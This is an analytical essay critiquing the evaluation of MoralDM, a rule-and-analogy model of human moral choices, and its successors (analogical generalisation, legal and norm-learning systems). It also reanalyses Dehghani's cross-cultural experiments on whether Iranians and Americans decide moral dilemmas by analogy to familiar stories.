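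Dehghani writes that the analogical module fails on the first case of every experiment because its library is empty. That can't be true of the twelve-dilemma test, where the module solved eleven dilemmas and failed only on one that the rules couldn't solve either. If it had started with an empty library, it could have solved at most ten. If the dilemma that the rules couldn't solve had come first, the program would have had no solution to store, and analogy would have failed on the second dilemma too. If that dilemma had come later, analogy would have failed on it and on the first one.

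The program could score 11 only if it started with solved cases, as in *MoralDM*. One of those cases was the dilemma that neither module could solve, so the researchers must have supplied its answer. This is a legitimate way to test learning from examples, but it makes the task easier because the program already has the right answers to eleven very similar dilemmas when it answers the twelfth.

### What a match leaves out

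The majority criterion counts the model's choice as correct when most participants made the same choice, whether that majority was 51 per cent or 95 per cent.

This can be misleading. Suppose 100 people answer each of three dilemmas, and two models predict how many will refuse to act.

| | People who refuse | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma 1 | 55 | 100 | 45 |
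| Dilemma 2 | 60 | 100 | 58 |
| Dilemma 3 | 95 | 100 | 93 |
| Majorities matched | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average error | | 30 people | about 5 people |

Model A matches the majority's choice more often than Model B, although its predictions are much further from what people did. Model B does worse on this criterion because of Dilemma 1, where the majority is so small that another sample of 100 people could easily have reversed it.

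Another way to compare the models is by likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the answers people gave. Model A gives these answers a probability of zero, because it predicts that nobody will act. It does better if it is changed to give each person a 70 per cent chance of refusing, the figure that best fits the 300 answers. Even then, the answers are about 60 billion times as probable under Model B.

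Cognitive modellers often don't use this measure. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) looked at 15 recent journal papers that used ACT-R, a framework for modelling human cognition, and found that none evaluated its models by likelihood. More common measures, such as the average squared error, would still favour Model B. Neither kind of measure is useful for MoralDM as it stands, because the model returns a single choice and no estimate of how many people would make it.

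The criterion also hides differences between people, which were the main subject of the original research. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports three experiments in which people with a protected value showed a stronger omission bias. Without a protected value, MoralDM's rules would divert the convoy, but Dehghani and colleagues don't compare this prediction with the answers of participants who lacked the value. That comparison would test the role of protected values in the model more directly than matching twelve majorities does.

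For the other four dilemmas, the published data don't include the majority's choice. Waldmann and Dieterich report average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6, not the share of students who favoured acting. The average can fall on the opposite side from the majority. If five students give ratings of 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, the average is 4.2, which is on the side of acting, but three of the five lean against it.

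It is also unclear which options the program chose between in these dilemmas. Waldmann and Dieterich wrote two versions of each dilemma, but the tests count each dilemma once. *MoralDM* describes a choice between the two versions, which no student had to make. The dissertation describes the torpedo dilemma as a choice between destroying the torpedo, which kills three soldiers, and letting it kill six. Students tended to favour destroying it, which is also the option with the higher utility if only lives count. Yet *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* states that participants chose the option with the lower utility in all eight dilemmas.

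### A program that always does nothing

Blass and Forbus tested their later version of MoralDM only on Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas, partly because the right answer in the other dilemmas they had was always to do nothing, "which means a system could perform well by chance".

Those other dilemmas presumably include Ritov and Baron's twelve. That fits Dehghani and colleagues' account of the participants' answers, and *The omission strategy* describes the study as showing that people tend to choose inaction in cases like the convoy. If so, a program that always chose inaction would score 12 out of 12, one more than MoralDM. So would a program that copied the most common decision in its case library without comparing cases. If the majority in the convoy dilemma is less secure than the 2008 papers assume, all three programs are affected equally.

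The published p-values don't take this into account. Dehghani and colleagues report p < 0.005 for the 8 correct choices out of 8, and Dehghani reports p < 0.01 for the 11 out of 12. Both fit a comparison with a program that tosses a coin for each dilemma:

- The chance of getting all 8 right is (½)⁸, or about 0.004.
- The chance of getting at least 11 of 12 right is 13/4096, or about 0.003.

Coin-tossing is a weak baseline for a program with a built-in preference for inaction. A program that ignored the dilemmas and chose inaction with a probability of 90 per cent each time would have about a 66 per cent chance of getting at least 11 of the 12 right.

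The calculation also treats each dilemma as a separate trial, but Ritov and Baron's dilemmas mostly have the same form, so a rule that selects inaction for one will usually select it for the rest. Twelve matches of this kind are much weaker evidence than twelve matches on unrelated problems. Analogy's 5 out of 8 is unimpressive even compared with coin-tossing, which would do at least as well 36 per cent of the time.

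The eight-dilemma test is smaller but more informative. If the program had to choose between acting on the threat and doing nothing in Waldmann and Dieterich's four dilemmas, the right answer was to act in those and to do nothing in Ritov and Baron's four. A program that always did nothing would then get 4 out of 8, as would one that always saved the larger number. MoralDM got all 8, so it must have distinguished between the two groups.

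That is the best result in the 2008 tests, but the published descriptions don't explain it. Dehghani and colleagues class the convoy dilemma as acting on the thing that threatens harm, and they would class destroying the torpedo the same way. Human lives are at stake in both, so some other feature must have led the program to act in one and not in the other, perhaps whether the harm was direct. Neither paper works through any of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas step by step, and the printed formulas give the wrong answer for throwing the bomb.

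With the same assumption about the choice, MoralDM and the program that always chooses to do nothing differ on five of the 16 dilemmas. MoralDM is right on four of these and wrong on one. If the two programs were equally good, MoralDM would still be right on at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time.

### What the modellers could adjust

A program's score also means less if its designers could adjust the program until it matched the data. Dehghani and colleagues had several opportunities to do this, and could have done so unintentionally.

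Dehghani chose the similarity threshold for precedents by trying values from 0.60 down to 0.35, in steps of 0.05, on four dilemmas picked at random from the test set. The module did best at 0.45, so he used that value in all the experiments. Part of the reported score therefore comes from dilemmas that had helped to set the threshold. At 0.50, the next value up, the program would have rejected the factory dilemma as a precedent for the convoy, which is the dissertation's main example.

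Tuning on four dilemmas and reporting results only for the rest would have avoided this problem. Still, the effect on the program's overall score was probably small, because the threshold doesn't affect the rules, which solved every dilemma in the eight-dilemma test without help. Choosing the four dilemmas at random and then keeping the threshold fixed was also better than setting a new value for each test.

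The protected values were entered by hand, but an independent survey of which values the participants held would have been a better source. Ritov and Baron's method includes questions of this kind.

The rules had the greatest influence on the result. Dehghani and colleagues based the preference for inaction and the adjustments for different kinds of intervention on psychological research, including the two studies used in the tests. The tests can therefore show whether the program reproduces a pattern its designers already knew, but not whether it would have predicted that pattern.

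The researchers used all twelve dilemmas from Ritov and Baron's first experiment and all four from Waldmann and Dieterich's, so they didn't select only the dilemmas that worked. They also reported that the rules failed on four dilemmas. They could have added four special rules, but they write in *MoralDM* that this would not be "cognitively plausible".

The evaluation left out the looping-track case from Waldmann and Dieterich's second experiment, which would have been a useful test of whether the program judges harm used as a means the way people do.

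### The builders' case for the fit

Dehghani and colleagues argue that the matches are meaningful because EA NLU translated the dilemmas with uniform conventions. This is a good argument for the eight-dilemma test, in which EA NLU translated every dilemma, but a much weaker one for the twelve-dilemma test, in which eight dilemmas were encoded by hand.

MoralDM also has the advantage of storing its reasons with each dilemma it solves, so researchers can inspect them. This let its builders trace the failure on the Israeli settlements to missing knowledge about the land. A statistical model that predicted "no" would have given them much less to examine. But the tests never compare the program's reasons with the participants' reasons, and these can differ even when the choices match, as with the national park in Tanner and Medin's unpublished study.

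Dehghani and colleagues also argue that the program needs both modules, writing that the two combined solved more dilemmas than either could alone. The scores in *MoralDM* support this for the 16 dilemmas taken together, of which rules alone solved 12, analogy alone solved 14 and the combination solved 15. Within each separate test, however, the combination did no better than the better module alone. Rules alone solved all eight dilemmas in one test, and analogy alone solved 11 of the 12 in the other.

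When solved precedents are available, adding the rules to analogy makes the model match people's choices on only one more dilemma. The rules matter more when there are no precedents. Adding analogy to the rules gains three dilemmas, all from the set in which always giving the same answer would have worked. These figures support having a fallback when one module returns nothing, but they are not good evidence that people combine rules and precedents in this way.

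Dehghani and colleagues also conclude that the results support order-of-magnitude reasoning as a model of people's sensitivity to quantities. To show this, they would need to remove the order-of-magnitude module and see whether the matches disappeared. A simpler rule of always choosing inaction when a protected value is at stake would give the same answers to Ritov and Baron's dilemmas. The tests also don't vary the number of lives within a dilemma, so a program that ignored the numbers could get the same score on those twelve dilemmas.

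### When does a good fit count as evidence?

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) criticise the habit of accepting a theory because it fits data closely. They argue that readers also need to know how flexible the theory is, how variable the data are and how likely other results were. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the theory could have fitted any plausible result.

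Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe disagreed, and offered six examples of lasting theories that had gained early support from good fits. Three came from psychology and three from other fields, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that a fit means something only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. They considered the examples from outside psychology good practice because it was clear which outcomes those theories ruled out, but they found flaws in the three psychological examples.

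MoralDM partly meets this condition. The program failed on one dilemma and its rules failed on four, so success wasn't guaranteed. But its builders knew the human answers in advance, and most of those answers were the same.

MoralDM can match either answer to the convoy dilemma, depending on the rules it is given. When most Iranian participants with a protected value for human life chose to divert the convoy, Dehghani added a rule that allows such sacrifices, and the program then matched the majority in all four dilemmas he had used in Iran. A match is therefore little evidence for the general design, though it may support a particular set of rules.

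The two 2008 papers don't give the size of the majority for any of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, so readers can't tell how many of the twelve majorities were large enough to rule out a model that chose differently.

Results published by 2008, such as the reversal that Bartels and Medin found, allowed more demanding tests. Students who held more of the three relevant protected values were less sensitive to quantity when naming a limit (a correlation of −0.57) but more sensitive when answering the five questions (+0.38). In MoralDM, a protected value can only make the comparison of outcomes coarser, so the program can't reproduce the second result. *MoralDM* cites this study as evidence that sensitivity depends on a person's focus of attention, but the program has no component for attention.

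Participants with many protected values mostly chose to act in Tanner and Medin's experiment, which would have been another difficult test for MoralDM. Both options had the same expected value, so MoralDM should class the outcomes as close and, with a protected value at stake, choose inaction. Its list of protected values doesn't distinguish duties to act from bans on causing harm, so the program would need a new kind of entry to match the participants' choices.

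## What does the model gain from more examples?

MoralDM can store each dilemma it solves, so its analogical module should improve as the case library grows. Dehghani and colleagues tested this in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*, using the eight dilemmas from the smaller of their two tests, all of which the program had solved. They built a case library from every possible selection of one to seven of these dilemmas, which gave 254 libraries. With each library, the analogical module tried to solve the remaining dilemmas without help from the first-principles module.

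The share of correct answers rose steadily with the number of precedents (a correlation of 0.97), and the share of dilemmas left unanswered fell (−0.95). The share of wrong answers rose from 18 per cent with one precedent to 25 per cent with seven, but this increase was not statistically significant.

### More answers, but no fewer mistakes

The module improved by answering more often, largely because of how it works. It tests each precedent separately and answers if at least one passes, so an added case may let it answer another dilemma but cannot stop it from answering one it already could. Suppose that two of the seven other dilemmas are acceptable precedents for a new one. A library of one case will lack both of them 71 per cent of the time, a library of three 29 per cent of the time, and a library of six never. The number of unanswered dilemmas would fall even if the precedents led to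 wrong answers.

The experiment provides little evidence about the quality of the extra answers. It included 280 tests with libraries of four cases but only eight with libraries of seven, one for each dilemma. The 25 per cent therefore represents two dilemmas, and one different answer would have made it 13 or 38 per cent. Blass and Forbus report that the module's highest accuracy in this experiment was 75 per cent, so with seven cases it apparently got six dilemmas right and two wrong. Tossing a coin for each dilemma would do at least as well about 14 per cent of the time.

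Mistakes may still have become a smaller share of the answers given. For example, if the module answered half of the tests when it had one precedent, the 18 per cent it got wrong would be more than a third of its answers, compared with a quarter when it had seven.

The two mistakes probably involve the same dilemmas that the module failed in the eight-dilemma test. Dehghani attributes those failures to the dilemmas' unusual causal structure. More precedents don't necessarily help with such dilemmas. Each accepted precedent has one vote, so in a large library the other precedents can outvote a misleading one. But if most of the accepted precedents are misleading, adding more like them makes the wrong answer more certain.

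The libraries held only correct decisions, so none of these mistakes came from a faulty precedent. The experiment tests learning from correct examples only.

Dehghani argues that as the program gains experience, it shifts from calculating outcomes to recognising familiar situations, and that it makes more moral choices as a result. In the 2008 version of the full program, however, this shift would not have changed any answers, because the rules already solved all eight dilemmas and the program used the rules' answer whenever analogy gave a different one.

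### Finding a precedent in a large memory

Comparing a new dilemma with every stored case is easy when there are only seven, but it takes longer as the library grows. In *SMTB*, Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026) ran SME on 5845 comparisons from earlier research, including 420 from MoralDM, in about 71 seconds, or 12 milliseconds per comparison. At that rate, comparing one new dilemma with a million stored cases would take more than three hours. Weitekamp and MacLellan's own matching program is 5 to 15 times as fast, but its running time would also grow in proportion to the number of stored cases.

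In *MAC/FAC*, Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) describe a method that needs less computation and is also meant to model human memory. They wanted to explain three findings that seem to conflict. Shared structure matters more than surface resemblance when people compare two things they already have in mind, but surface resemblance matters more when they retrieve something from memory. Yet people do sometimes recall a case that shares only its structure with the present one.

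The name MAC/FAC stands for "many are called but few are chosen". The program has two stages, a quick filter and a careful comparison:

1. For each case, it keeps a content vector, which is a list of numbers recording how much of each kind of relation and attribute the case contains.
2. When a new case arrives, the program multiplies each number in its vector by the corresponding number in a stored vector and adds up the results. It does this for every stored case.
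3. It keeps the case with the highest total, and up to two others if their totals are close.
4. It runs SME on these cases only and returns up to three mappings, again dropping any that score well below the best.

The filter still checks every case, but multiplying numbers is much faster than aligning structures, and a computer can process all the cases in parallel.

The filter ignores who throws what at whom, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the new dilemma is about throwing a guest onto a bomb, and its vector contains one bomb, one throwing and two events of dying. A stored dilemma about throwing the bomb onto the patio has the same counts, so its total is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Another stored dilemma, about pushing a bus into the path of a train, shares only the two events of dying, so its total is 4. The filter therefore ranks the patio case higher. But most participants gave opposite answers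 to the two bomb dilemmas, so the bus case is the better precedent.

SME can correct the order in the second stage, but doesn't always. *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning* (Blass, 2016) reports that SME also rates cases with similar features as good matches even when they differ morally.

### Merging similar cases

Blass and Forbus try to solve this problem with analogical generalisation, using a program called SAGE (Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine). SAGE processes cases one at a time:

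1. It uses MAC/FAC to find the stored case or generalisation most similar to the new case.
2. If the similarity is below a set threshold, it stores the new case separately. A later case may still merge with it.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, it merges the two. Things that correspond but differ, such as a bomb and a train, become one abstract thing.
4. It keeps every fact from the merged cases, along with the share of cases in which the fact was true.
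5. When SME later compares the generalisation with a new dilemma, it uses only the facts whose share is above a cutoff.

The table shows how this would work for three of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas, with the facts simplified. SAGE first merges the dilemma about throwing a bomb onto a patio with the one about redirecting a train onto a side track. It then adds the dilemma in which someone can destroy a torpedo, but doing so would kill other soldiers.

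| Fact | Bomb | Train | Share after two cases | Share after adding the torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting prevents another harm | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| The harm caused by acting is not the means of preventing the other harm | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| The right choice is to act | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| The threat is a bomb | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| The threat is a train | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.33 |
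| The setting is a restaurant | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.33 |

With a cutoff of 0.4, SME would still use the bomb and the restaurant after two cases but would leave them out after three. The causal facts would then determine how well a new dilemma about a bomb in a restaurant matches, even though it shares those details with one of the merged cases.

Merging can also go wrong. SAGE might merge the two bomb dilemmas because they are very similar, and the resulting generalisation would contain two opposite decisions, each with a share of 0.5. Whether this happens depends on the similarity threshold and the order in which the cases arrive.

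### Eight dilemmas in confusable pairs

In their 2015 experiment, Blass and Forbus used four pairs of dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich, one of which is the pair of bomb dilemmas. In one dilemma of each pair, harm is a side effect and the right answer is to act, while in the other, harm is a means and the right answer is to do nothing. Each dilemma therefore has three matches of the same moral kind among the other seven, and four confounds, including the very similar dilemma it is paired with.

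For each dilemma, Blass and Forbus built a separate training library from every possible selection of the other seven. The program retrieved the most similar precedent and checked its candidate inferences against the known facts of the new dilemma. If any inference contradicted a fact, the program rejected the precedent and tried the next one. If it ran out of precedents, it searched the library once more without the rejected cases.

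Blass and Forbus compared four ways of searching the library:

| What the program searched | Correct with seven cases | How often it needed a further retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, using SME alone | 8 of 8 | never, as it compared every case |
| Generalisations, using MAC/FAC | 8 of 8 | 25% |
| Generalisations and individual cases, using MAC/FAC | 8 of 8 | 25% |
| Individual cases, using MAC/FAC | 6 of 8 | 35% |

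Searching generalisations was exactly as accurate as the exhaustive search at every library size. This includes libraries of one case, where there is nothing to merge, so the program must also have been able to use cases that SAGE had left unmerged.

With one to four cases, the three MAC/FAC methods did about equally well. With five to seven, searching only generalisations did significantly better than the other two methods. It also rejected the fewest precedents before finding an answer, and searching generalisations and individual cases together rejected the most.

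When the program searched individual cases, its accuracy fell from close to 100 per cent with four cases in the library to 75 per cent in the largest libraries, which had seven. In a supplement to the article, Blass and Forbus explain that MAC/FAC returns at most three mappings, and often fewer, and that the program searches only twice. Two searches were often enough to consider every case in a library of four, but when the library contained all four confounds, the program could use up both searches on cases that looked similar but had the wrong answer.

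### One good example is enough

The supplement also reports that all four methods were usually right if the library contained even one match, and that none could answer without a match. For a program that is right whenever a match is present and silent otherwise, accuracy at each library size depends only on how the libraries were built:

| Cases in the library | Number of tests | Tests with at least one match in the library |
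|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 43% |
| 2 | 168 | 71% |
| 3 | 280 | 89% |
| 4 | 280 | 97% |
| 5 | 168 | 100% |
| 6 | 56 | 100% |
| 7 | 8 | 100% |

Over all 1016 tests, such a program's accuracy would have a correlation of 0.40 with library size and 0.64 with the number of matches. Blass and Forbus report the same two correlations for the exhaustive search and for generalisations alone, so these two methods seem to have behaved almost exactly like the hypothetical program.

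Additional cases improve the program's accuracy by making it more likely that the library contains a match. The first match is enough, so the program doesn't gradually refine its idea of a permissible sacrifice. SAGE lets the program find this match without comparing every case, even when there are several confounds. That is a useful result about retrieval, although a library of seven cases is too small to show whether it would hold for thousands.

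### What the program knew in advance

Perfect accuracy with seven cases is less impressive than it sounds. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that, because of the consistency check, all four methods could only give the right answer or no answer. They counted a missing answer as a failure, but a program that never acts on a bad precedent has a large advantage over one that can.

The check depends on facts that the program derived from rules before it looked for a precedent, including whether the harm would be the means of preventing a greater harm. The solved patio case includes the statement that its harm is not a means. If the program applies this case to throwing a guest onto the bomb, the match presumably implies that the guest's death is not a means either. The program has already derived that it is, so it rejects the precedent.

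Given these facts, the program could solve all eight dilemmas without any examples by following a single rule: act if the harm is a side effect, and otherwise do nothing.

Blass and Forbus also added a justification to the description and decision in each training case, stating that the choice was right because of a list of facts. They compare this to a parent who tells a child a moral story and explains why the ending was right. This is a sensible way to teach, but it means that each training case already identified the relevant facts.

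Blass and Forbus write that the program followed the doctrine of double effect "without being given it explicitly". That is true of the general rule, but the program did receive the doctrine's central distinction as a ready-made fact, and then an explained example of how to use it. The experiment shows that the program can find and reuse a relevant precedent, but not that it can discover which distinction matters.

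The distinction Blass and Forbus supplied, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, may also be the wrong one. In all eight dilemmas, harm is a means exactly when the action is done to a victim, so either fact would give the same answers. In Waldmann and Dieterich's looping-track case, the harm is a means but the action is done to the train. A program that classed the deaths as a means would probably reject the side-track precedent and choose inaction, although students tended to accept the action. Blass and Forbus mention that other findings contradict the doctrine of double effect, but they use it as the simplest account of these eight results.

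### Was it better than the 2008 version?

Blass and Forbus report that their exhaustive search was significantly more accurate than the 2008 module with libraries of one to six cases. They say the comparison used "the same eight test cases". With seven cases in the library, the difference between 8 and 6 correct answers was not quite significant (p = 0.07). They attribute the improvement to the new consistency check and the facts worked out in advance.

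The earlier publications describe a different set of dilemmas, including four from Ritov and Baron. Blass and Forbus took all eight of theirs from Waldmann and Dieterich, so the two sets can share at most four.

Blass and Forbus could have run the old module on the new dilemmas, but the article doesn't indicate that they did. It cites the 2008 experiment for the old module's results, including the same correlation of 0.97. The new version may well be better, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the new method from that of the different dilemmas. One set had pairs designed to be easily confused, while the other mixed two kinds of problem.

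The correlations can't be compared directly either. Dehghani and colleagues calculated theirs from the results for the seven library sizes. The 0.40 is consistent with a calculation from individual tests, which gives a much lower number for the same improvement. For the hypothetical program in the table, the correlation would be about 0.86 if calculated from the seven percentages.

### What happened to the coarse comparison?

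Blass and Forbus dropped the 2008 program's requirement that a precedent have the same order-of-magnitude relation as the new dilemma. They replaced it with the consistency check, which doesn't depend on the subject matter and so can work for analogies outside morality.

The comparison still appears in the justifications. The one for the patio case includes the claim that neither throwing the bomb nor doing nothing affects significantly more people than the alternative, although throwing it kills one person and doing nothing leaves nine to die. The program therefore treats one and nine as similar, but this is now only one of several facts and doesn't decide whether a precedent counts.

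MoralDM was meant to show that rules, coarse comparison and analogy work together. In 2015, the program made every choice by analogy, used rules only to prepare the descriptions, and no longer used order-of-magnitude relations to filter precedents. Its success therefore doesn't support the original combination. It doesn't count against coarse comparison either, because both versions of each of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas had the same numbers, so no comparison of the numbers could have identified which version to accept. Testing the combination would require dilemmas that vary in both numbers and causal structure, and versions of the program with each part removed in turn.

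### From dilemmas to common sense, law and norms

Blass's 2016 article proposes a program that learns one person's morals instead of a majority's. The user would tell it a moral story, and it would collect similar stories from other people. The user would then say which of these illustrate the same principle. The program would predict the user's answers. It would count as having mastered the principle once its predictions were consistently right and the main facts in its generalisation had stopped changing.

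The stories that the user rejected would serve as near-misses, cases that almost fit a concept but don't belong to it. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) introduces ALIGN, a program that combines near-misses with analogical generalisation. This approach would make confounds useful, because comparing the two bomb dilemmas could show which difference matters. The model might then learn the distinction that Blass and Forbus had to supply.

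Blass also wanted to give the program more common sense. Someone who reads that a brick fell on a person infers that the person was hurt and so became unhappy, but a program needs knowledge to make each inference. In Blass and Forbus, *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining*, this knowledge comes from "common sense units", medium-sized collections of facts drawn from experience. *Analogical Chaining with Natural Language Instruction for Commonsense Reasoning* describes how each analogy adds an inference that the next analogy can use, much as a logical proof chains rules together.

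People can teach such units through stories of one to three sentences in simplified English. Blass and Forbus (2016), in *Natural Language Instruction for Analogical Reasoning*, found that adding these stories improved the program's reasoning. If this worked for moral dilemmas, experimenters might no longer have to add by hand the fact that a bus's passengers die when a trolley hits the bus.

The group later applied analogical generalisation to law. In *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset*, Blass and Forbus present court cases about assault, battery, trespass and self-defence, which a language system translated into logic. In *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*, they extract general patterns from legal cases and apply them to new cases, either by analogy or after converting the patterns into rules.

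Legal cases suit this approach better than moral dilemmas do in one respect, because the justification for a training case can come from the court instead of the experimenter. Common-law courts are supposed to follow precedents, and judges publish both their decisions and their reasons. But predicting a court's decision correctly would provide little evidence about how people without legal training judge a dilemma.

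*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) presents a method for learning, from what people state directly, both what they usually do and what they ought to do. Olson and Forbus's slides, *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, illustrate the difference with "people often cheat" and "you should not cheat". A program that learned only from the frequency of behaviour could confuse the two. MoralDM's case library avoids this problem because it contains judgements about what to do, but it still relies on what most people judge to be right.

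*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) uses logical rules instead of analogy to resolve conflicts between norms. Its program, SocialBot, decides whether it may pass on information about a user, and by default it may not. If a user, Karli, says that SocialBot must share her health conditions with her children, and later says not to share her medical records, the later, broader prohibition cancels the earlier permission. In the opposite order, the narrower permission would become an exception to the prohibition. When a permission and a prohibition overlap but neither includes the other, the prohibition wins, whichever came first.

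This differs sharply from Blass's earlier view, in 2016, that a rule-based moral program would need a rule for every possible trade-off or would freeze when obligations conflicted. Olson and colleagues' program avoids freezing by using a few general priorities based on the order and breadth of the norms. These priorities work well for one person's privacy instructions, but they don't settle which of two lives to save. Olson and colleagues also note that the program can't weigh the norms of several people.

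SocialBot answered all 1536 test dialogues correctly. Olson and colleagues generated the dialogues to cover every combination of conflicts, preferences and questions in their design, and wrote the correct answers themselves. In one dialogue, Plato first forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates and then allows sharing his preferences about juice. SocialBot refuses to tell Socrates that Plato likes juice, which counts as correct, although some people might take Plato's second statement as permission. The perfect score shows that the program applies its rules as intended. To compare its answers with human judgements, researchers would have to ask people what they think Plato meant.

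Gentner and Forbus (2025) review four decades of work with SME and argue that analogical learning needs less data than deep learning and produces models that people can inspect. The 2015 experiment fits both claims, since one matching case was usually enough and people could inspect its justification. However, the program also received much information that the number of examples doesn't measure, including the knowledge base, the rules that classified each harm and the explanation attached to each solved case.

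## Do people judge by the stories they know, and can the model reproduce this?

MoralDM's tests on the psychologists' dilemmas can't show whether people consult precedents when they make moral choices. Dehghani therefore ran experiments in which participants had to draw any precedent from their own memories. He rewrote stories that most Iranians know, asked Iranian and American participants what the hero should do, and then ran MoralDM on the same material.

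Dehghani had reason to think that analogy might matter here, because Islamic jurists use a form of it called qiyas to extend a known ruling to a case that the texts don't cover. In his example, jurists forbid nabidh, an alcoholic drink made from dates, because it intoxicates, which they take to be the reason the Qur'an forbids wine. They don't accept an analogy that rests only on physical resemblance, much as surface similarity counts for little in structure-mapping theory.

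Whether ordinary people learn morals from stories is more contested. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez doubts that moral stories teach much to children, who often miss the theme. She and her colleagues asked schoolchildren and university students which of several stories was most like one they had just read. At every age, the most popular choice had the same actions but a different theme. Dehghani replies that children generally notice surface features before relations, so a story they hear many times may make sense to them only when they are older.

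### A wrestler who loses on purpose

In a pilot survey, 199 Iranians listed the cultural and moral stories that came to mind. Dehghani chose three of the stories mentioned most often that were neither religious nor political. All the stories on his shortlist praised sacrifice.

One is the story of Pourya Vali, a champion wrestler who loses a match on purpose after overhearing his young opponent's mother pray that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money.

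The experimenters never showed this story to the participants. Each person read one of four new versions about an athlete called Ali and decided whether he should win, or lose and make the mother happy.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Surface | Ali plays ping-pong, hears the mother outside a stadium, and her son needs the money to get married |
| Structure | Ali is still a champion wrestler, but the mother wants her son to buy her expensive new clothes |
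| Both | Ali plays ping-pong, and the mother wants the clothes |
| Values | Ali is the challenger, and the mother prays that her famous son will keep his status |

Participants then named any story the dilemma reminded them of and listed the similarities and differences. Dehghani predicted that Iranians would still apply Pourya Vali's decision when only surface details changed, because a champion would still be giving up his status to help someone in need. Changing the structure should stop them from applying it. Americans, who don't know the story, should respond to all four versions alike.

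The participants were 364 students and final-year school pupils in Iran and 48 undergraduates at Northwestern. The American versions had more familiar names and sports, such as tennis instead of wrestling.

| Version | Iranians who chose to lose | Iranians who recalled Pourya Vali | Americans who chose to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 83% | 66% | 7% |
| Structure | 65% | 56% | 0% |
| Both | 82% | 51% | 0% |
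| Values | 68% | 43% | 0% |

Among Iranians, the falls from 83 to 65 and 68 per cent were statistically significant and fit the prediction. The 82 per cent for the version with both changes does not fit, because that version includes the same structural change that lowered the figure to 65 per cent, so it should have blocked the inference too.

Dehghani suspects that this version reminded people of other stories. Iranians know several similar stories that also praise sacrifice, including one about another wrestler and one about a running match. Among people who chose to lose, 31 per cent named a different story after reading the version with both changes, compared with 12 per cent after the surface version. The explanation is plausible, but Dehghani arrived at it after seeing the results.

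### The tank and the train

The other two stories involve risking or giving up one's life. During the Iran–Iraq war, a boy called Hossein throws himself under a tank with a grenade and stops the enemy's advance. In the surface version, the war is between Bosnians and Serbs, and buses replace the tanks. In the structure version, the boy could instead warn his commander, who would order a strike by other units. In the values version, the boy is a Serb fighting Bosnians, so he is no longer defending Muslim land.

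In the last story, a farmer finds a railway line blocked by a landslide. He sets fire to his coat and stands on the track to stop an approaching train. The surface version has a man with a flashlight, a collapsed bridge and a bus. In the structure version, the farmer could have the station manager reroute the train, and standing on the track might bring him fame and a cash prize. This story has no values version.

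| Version | Tank: Iranians choosing sacrifice | Tank: Americans | Train: Iranians choosing sacrifice | Train: Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 50% | 33% | 83% | 46% |
| Structure | 32% | 17% | 56% | 37% |
| Both | 45% | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Values | 30% | 22% | – | – |

The train story gave the clearest results. Iranian children read it in their third-grade schoolbook, so participants presumably knew only one version. Recall depended mainly on surface similarity, as it does in laboratory studies. When the scenario kept the farmer and the train, 98 per cent recalled the story, compared with about 87 per cent when it did not. Changing the structure clearly reduced sacrifice, whether or not the surface changed too.

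### Were people following the stories?

Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues (2009), in *Analogy and moral decision making*, call access to structurally similar stories "the differentiating factor" in responses across versions and between the two cultures. Their best evidence is what participants wrote about similarities and differences between the dilemma and the traditional story. Among the Iranians, 92 per cent of those who noted a structural similarity to the wrestler story chose to lose, while 71 per cent of those who noted a structural difference chose to win. The other two stories show the same pattern. Even participants who rejected the sacrifice often explained how the dilemma differed from the traditional story.

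However, participants wrote these lists after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choices rather than reporting what led to them. Someone who has just decided that Ali should lose will easily think of similarities between him and Pourya Vali, while someone who has decided that Ali should win will look for differences.

Recall offers a more direct test, because people who think of Pourya Vali should be more willing to lose than people who don't. Dehghani reports that 76 per cent of those who recalled the story chose to lose. He doesn't report the rate among those who didn't recall it, but it can be estimated from his tables. In the version with both changes, 51 per cent of people recalled the story, and 42 per cent both recalled it and chose to lose. Since 82 per cent chose to lose overall, the other 40 per cent must have come from the 49 per cent who didn't recall the story.

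| Version | Chose to lose, among those who recalled the story | Chose to lose, among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 83% | 82% |
| Structure | 64% | 66% |
| Both | 82% | 82% |
| Values | 77% | 61% |

These estimates assume that nearly everyone answered both questions. In three of the four versions, recalling the story made almost no difference to people's choices. Some people may have applied the story without naming it, or applied a similar one. Still, if analogy with Pourya Vali was driving the choices, people who had him in mind should have chosen more differently from the rest. The other two stories can't settle the matter, since few participants failed to recall them. In the tank story there was a modest link, with 92 per cent of those who chose sacrifice recalling it, compared with 83 per cent of the rest.

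The structural changes also gave people different reasons to act. Expensive clothes are a weaker reason than a house to throw a match. A boy has less need to die under a bus if his commander can order a strike. Someone who had never heard the traditional stories could respond to these differences.

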